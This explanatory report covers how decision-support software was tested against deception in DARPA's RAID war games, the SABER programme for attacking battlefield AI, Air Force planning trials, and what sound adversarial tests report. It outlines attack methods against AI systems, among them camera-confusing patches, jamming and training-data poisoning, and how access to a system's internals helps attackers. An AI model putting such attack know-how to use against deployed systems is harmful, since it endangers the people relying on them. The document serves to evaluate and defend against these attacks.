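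Comparing the system with the staff can also hide a failure they share. If a decoy makes the system 980 metres wrong and the staff 1,000 metres wrong, the system has still beaten its standard. The second definition also counts how often the system beats the staff, but not by how much. A system could be 10 metres better than the staff in 95 of 100 battles and two kilometres worse in the other five, and still pass a 90% threshold.

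An earlier US Army planning program, CADET, shows how this can happen. Kott and Ownby describe a blind test in which nine Army and Marine officers graded battle plans without knowing whether CADET or human planners had produced them. On a ten-point scale, CADET averaged 4.2 and the humans 4.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judges did not feel that CADET paid too little attention to the enemy, even though it did not look ahead at all or reason about deception or concealment. They saw only the written plans, so no opponent could exploit these omissions during the test.

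### How the RAID war games worked

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making programme (RAID) from 2004 to 2008. One of the software's two main parts, the Adversarial Reasoning Module, predicted what Red would do next and suggested how Blue should respond. It estimated the goals and mood of Red's teams from their behaviour and searched through possible moves and countermoves.

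The Deception Reasoning Module searched for hidden forces, decoys and feints. Besides the deception-robust estimator described earlier, it used a calculation that compared what Red would give up to carry out a deception with what Red would gain if it worked. It then sent the other module the likely locations of unseen Red teams.

Kott and Milks wanted to test RAID in realistic battles, but they found few real battles with reliable records of where the enemy had been. Exercises with real soldiers were expensive and hard to control. They therefore used a US Army combat simulation in which people commanded both sides. Blue typically had 18 teams of four soldiers and five armoured vehicles, while Red had 20 teams of three fighters. Each game took about two hours and covered a city area two kilometres square.

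The Red cell, usually five or six experienced war-gamers, had no script and could use whatever tactics they liked. In half of the games, Blue's commander had a staff of four to estimate where Red was and what it would do. In the other half, RAID replaced the staff.

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the first two experiments, from 2005. In each pair of games, the same commander fought the same mission from the same starting positions, once with the staff and once with RAID. The two games were several days apart, and their order varied. Nobody told the Red cell which kind of game it was playing, and its members said afterwards that they could not tell.

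### Nine feints in plain view

In the 2005 games, both sides could see the position, strength and movement of every unit, so Red could not hide anything or use decoys. It could still move teams to draw attention away from its real aim. It tried nine of these feints, of which RAID identified four and the staff identified three.

Ownby and Kott find this encouraging but acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. RAID and the staff played separate games, so their detection rates depend on how many feints Red tried against each. If each faced nine feints, of which RAID detected four and the staff three, RAID's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%, and the staff's from 7% to 70%. If each faced only some of the nine, both observed rates were higher but rest on even fewer cases.

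On the first reading, RAID missed more than half of the feints with every Red team in plain view. The staff, whose performance was the standard for RAID, missed slightly more. A commander deciding whether to rely on RAID's feint warnings would care more about how many feints it missed than about how it compared with the staff.

The number of false alarms also matters, because a system that labels every movement a feint will catch all nine feints. *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) describes a plan to count false positives, defined as Red actions that RAID predicted but that did not occur. Ownby and Kott's text gives no such count for feints. If RAID raised two false alarms alongside its four correct warnings, two thirds of its warnings were right, but the share falls to one in 11 if it raised 40.

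The organisers also scored each battle on Blue's progress, casualties on both sides and harm to civilians. Over the nine pairs of games in the second experiment, Blue averaged 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ownby and Kott give the statistical significance as 81%, below the 95% that researchers usually require. Over both experiments, Blue scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. If RAID and the staff had been equally good, Blue would have scored higher with RAID in at least 11 pairs about 24% of the time.

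These scores are consistent with RAID being about as useful as four experienced people, the programme's goal for that year. They are weaker evidence about the quality of its estimates, because commanders using RAID had to follow its general recommendations, and one could have won with good advice about timing despite a poor picture of Red. RAID had a clearer lead in predicting where Red's teams would go. The staff's average error was about twice as large.

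RAID also looked for Red teams with low morale. The organisers had told some teams to act out particular emotions and record how they did so. RAID and the staff generally picked out the same teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game, it labelled a team on Blue's flank as cowardly. The commander decided not to reinforce that flank, and the team never attacked.

An adaptive Red that knew RAID tried to detect cowardice could exploit this success by having a good team hang back until Blue stopped guarding the flank. The organisers' instructions made the outward signs of emotion a reliable guide to how each team would behave, so the games did not test whether RAID could detect faked signs.

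### Estimating the positions of hidden forces

Later games were closer to a real battle. Each side began with information on only about 20% to 25% of the other's force and learned more from what its soldiers and sensors observed. Red could now hide, so the Deception Reasoning Module had to detect concealment as well as feints.

Kott and Milks measured accuracy by drawing a circle around each estimated position of a Red team. They enlarged all the circles together until half of the real teams lay inside them, and the radius at that point was the score. Sixty percent of RAID's estimates scored 76 metres or less, while the same share of the staff's scored 115 metres or less. About 34% of RAID's estimates scored 50 metres or less, compared with about 10% of the staff's.

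This is a much larger advantage than RAID had in detecting feints, but the measure ignores the less accurate half of each estimate. Suppose ten of Red's 20 teams are within 70 metres of where RAID places them, and the other ten are hiding 900 metres away, ready to attack. The score would be 70 metres, but it would be 900 if the circles had to contain 60% of the teams instead of 50%. Kott and Milks acknowledge that this change in threshold could significantly change the conclusions.

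The measure also does little to penalise belief in decoys. Adding another circle can never increase the radius needed to cover half of the real teams, so a system that correctly locates Red's teams but also reports five that do not exist scores no worse than one that reports only the real teams. Blue's commander could still send part of his force to deal with the five nonexistent teams.

Part of the gap between RAID and the staff may come from how the organisers collected the estimates. The software recorded RAID's estimates every minute, whereas the staff recorded new ones about every 15 minutes. A Red team walking at one metre a second covers the 39-metre difference between 76 and 115 metres in 39 seconds. If the analysis used staff estimates even a minute old, it counted some of Red's movement as the staff's error.

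RAID and the staff also estimated different battles. Each game developed differently, so the experiment compared two sets of results rather than two estimates made from the same reports. Running RAID in the background during the staff's games, without showing anyone its output, would have provided the direct comparison in Kott and Milks's second definition.

### How good was the human standard?

*Kinetic and Cyber* (2015), a later review of the RAID work and another series of war games called MDC2, looks at why the staff did worse. Staff members often settled on a familiar pattern and discounted evidence against it, which led to gross errors when Red was inventive. In MDC2, commanders interpreted the available information correctly only about 60% of the time.

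Conferring with colleagues did not reliably help. In one MDC2 experiment, three of seven discussions improved the commander's understanding, two distracted him from something more important, and two strengthened a mistaken view. In RAID, staffs that conferred more often tended to have less accurate estimates. They may have conferred more because the battle was confusing, so the correlation does not show that conferring caused the errors.

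The review's findings support using software as a second opinion, but they also show that the staff's estimates are a weak standard for testing deception. An inventive Red causes large errors in those estimates, so a system can be more accurate than the staff and still be badly wrong. If a deception puts the staff's estimate off by 600 metres and RAID's off by 400 metres, RAID has outperformed the staff by more than it usually does, but Blue's reserve may still be on the wrong side of the city.

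*Kinetic and Cyber* also reports clear statistical evidence that Blue did better when its estimates of Red's position were more accurate. This suggests that the location errors mattered, but doing better could also have caused some of the accuracy, because a Blue force that is winning gets closer to Red and sees more of it.

### An opponent that could not learn

The Red cell in the RAID experiments could invent its own deceptions, which makes the experiments much more informative than a replay of old cases. But Red did not know whether it was deceiving people or software. The organisers withheld this because they could not have compared RAID with the staff fairly if Red had played differently against RAID.

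Because Red did not know which opponent it faced, it also could not learn how to deceive RAID in particular. Suppose one trick fools RAID 80% of the time and the staff 20% of the time, while another fools each of them 55% of the time. If half of the games use RAID, Red sees the first trick work 50% of the time and the second 55%, so it will prefer the second. If Red knew it was facing RAID, it would soon switch to the first. The published results therefore show how RAID performed against deceptions that Red designed for Blue in general.

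One part of RAID's software compared Red's current behaviour with its past behaviour. A Red that knew this could have staged the past behaviour to mislead RAID, as Red did with its attacks on the small depot in the earlier example. When Kott and Ownby set out possible methods for RAID, they listed as an unsolved problem how to stop Red from using a pattern-recognition system to deceive Blue.

A third group of games could have measured the danger without spoiling the comparison. In those games, the Red cell would have known it was facing RAID, had a copy to practise on, and reused any trick that worked. Comparing Blue's results in those games with its results against the uninformed Red would have shown how much RAID's performance depended on Red's ignorance. Kott and Milks report that the Army later tried RAID in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles and began adopting it, but they give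 no results for deception in those exercises.

### Current defence programmes

DARPA's current programme for attacking military AI, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), varies what Red knows. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly shown such attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can inspect the model. It is unclear how well the same attacks would work in a real operation. DARPA's *SABER* page concludes that the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

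Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describes a 24-month programme that is hiring companies to form a team that will attack two existing systems, a self-driving ground vehicle and a small drone. The attackers can combine physical objects, such as printed patches that confuse a camera, with hacking and electronic jamming. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, plans nine months of work on each system, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The attackers can improve their methods between experiments.

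DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out four levels of access for attackers, from "white-box", which normally means that they can see inside the model, to "hidden-box", in which they presumably cannot even send it trial inputs. The experiments will also test ways of poisoning training data and examine how easily Blue can notice an attack. Comparing results across the access levels would show how much Blue's performance depends on keeping its system secret, which the RAID games could not show.

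SABER scores the attackers by combining damage, time and cost:

R = 1/(θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is Blue's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a normalised scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. A higher R means a more effective attack. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour slows to 8, P is 0.4. With T at 0.5, C at 0.3 and equal weights, the three figures average 0.4, so R is 2.5.

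Counting time and cost makes sense, because an attack that takes a year to prepare may be useless in a war. But a single score can hide what has changed. If the attackers cut T from 0.5 to 0.2 and the vehicle still travels at 8 kilometres an hour, R rises by 33% to 3.3. This exceeds the 20% improvement that Bastian sets for the third experiment, although the attack does no more damage than before. Anyone using the results would need the three components as well as R.

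SABER will also leave much of the fusion problem untested. It covers systems that recognise objects and navigate, but not ones that infer what real troops intend, and DARPA excludes language models. The programme does not include improving Blue's defences, although the attackers will share what they learn with the teams that run the systems.

DARPA has begun awarding SABER contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports one worth $3.9 million, and the software company Kitware has announced a $4 million contract for work on physical attacks. No SABER results appear to be public as of October 2026. Participants in the field experiments need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see the most useful findings.

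Other current tests measure how much AI helps military staff when no opponent is trying to mislead it. In the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams and military operators produce plans for simulated battles. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, from the US military's news service DVIDS, gives results for the third event in 2025. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

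The gap between 97% and 48% is partly due to comparing the best tool with human performance in general. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress, which had no effect on the software. This is realistic because commanders do work under stress, but the result therefore also measures how well people cope with pressure.

DVIDS discusses false information that the software might make up and the difficulty of simulating weather, but it does not mention an opponent who plants evidence. A plan that suits the reported situation can look workable but prove disastrous if Red has staged that situation. Even without a deceiver, the tools in the second event could propose bad or nonsensical options, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The experiments have continued in 2026 with a two-week event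 that combined tools from earlier ones to speed up decisions across air, space and other operations, as described in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026).

### What a sound test reports

A useful test result includes what Red knew. The table shows an invented report for a system that helps Blue choose between the two roads. Each row covers 100 attacks.

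| What Red knew about the system | Red's teams tied up by the deception, out of 20 | Attacks Blue stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Red did not deceive | 0 | 80% |
| Nothing | 4 | 70% |
| The general method | 4 | 55% |
| Everything, with a copy to practise on | 6 | 30% |

Averaging the four rows gives 59%, which does not describe any opponent Blue will face. The last row is the test's estimate of the worst case. The true worst case may be lower, because another Red cell might find a better deception. Testing can therefore show that a system is weak but cannot prove it safe. The result is more convincing if Red had skilled people, plenty of time and a reward for succeeding.

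The second column matters because the six teams that run the deception are not available for the main attack. Blue might stop only 30% of these attacks but suffer less from each one that gets through. Blue would be much worse off if one person with a radio could run the same deception. A report should therefore list the teams, equipment and preparation time Red used, along with the damage Red caused.

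A test should record every attempt to fool the system, including failures. If each new trick has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, an opponent who tries 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. An opponent with a copy of the system can do this before the battle and then use only the successful trick. A test in which the opponent tried one trick would usually miss the problem. Even if 30 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could be almost 10%.

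A program can try thousands of deceptions against a copy of the system overnight, but only the kinds its designers included, such as moving decoys or altering readings. People can think of other kinds, such as having a brave team pretend to be cowardly, and the program can then look for the most damaging version of each.

Finally, the tests must include games in which Red does not deceive, and neither Blue's commander nor the system's operators should know which games those are. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur in fewer than 2% of honest cases, Blue needs about 150 honest cases with no false alarms. Each RAID experiment had only 20 to 30 games, so counting one result per game would take years. Counting each Red movement as a case would be quicker, but movements in the same game are related, so Blue would need more than 150 of them, spread over many games.
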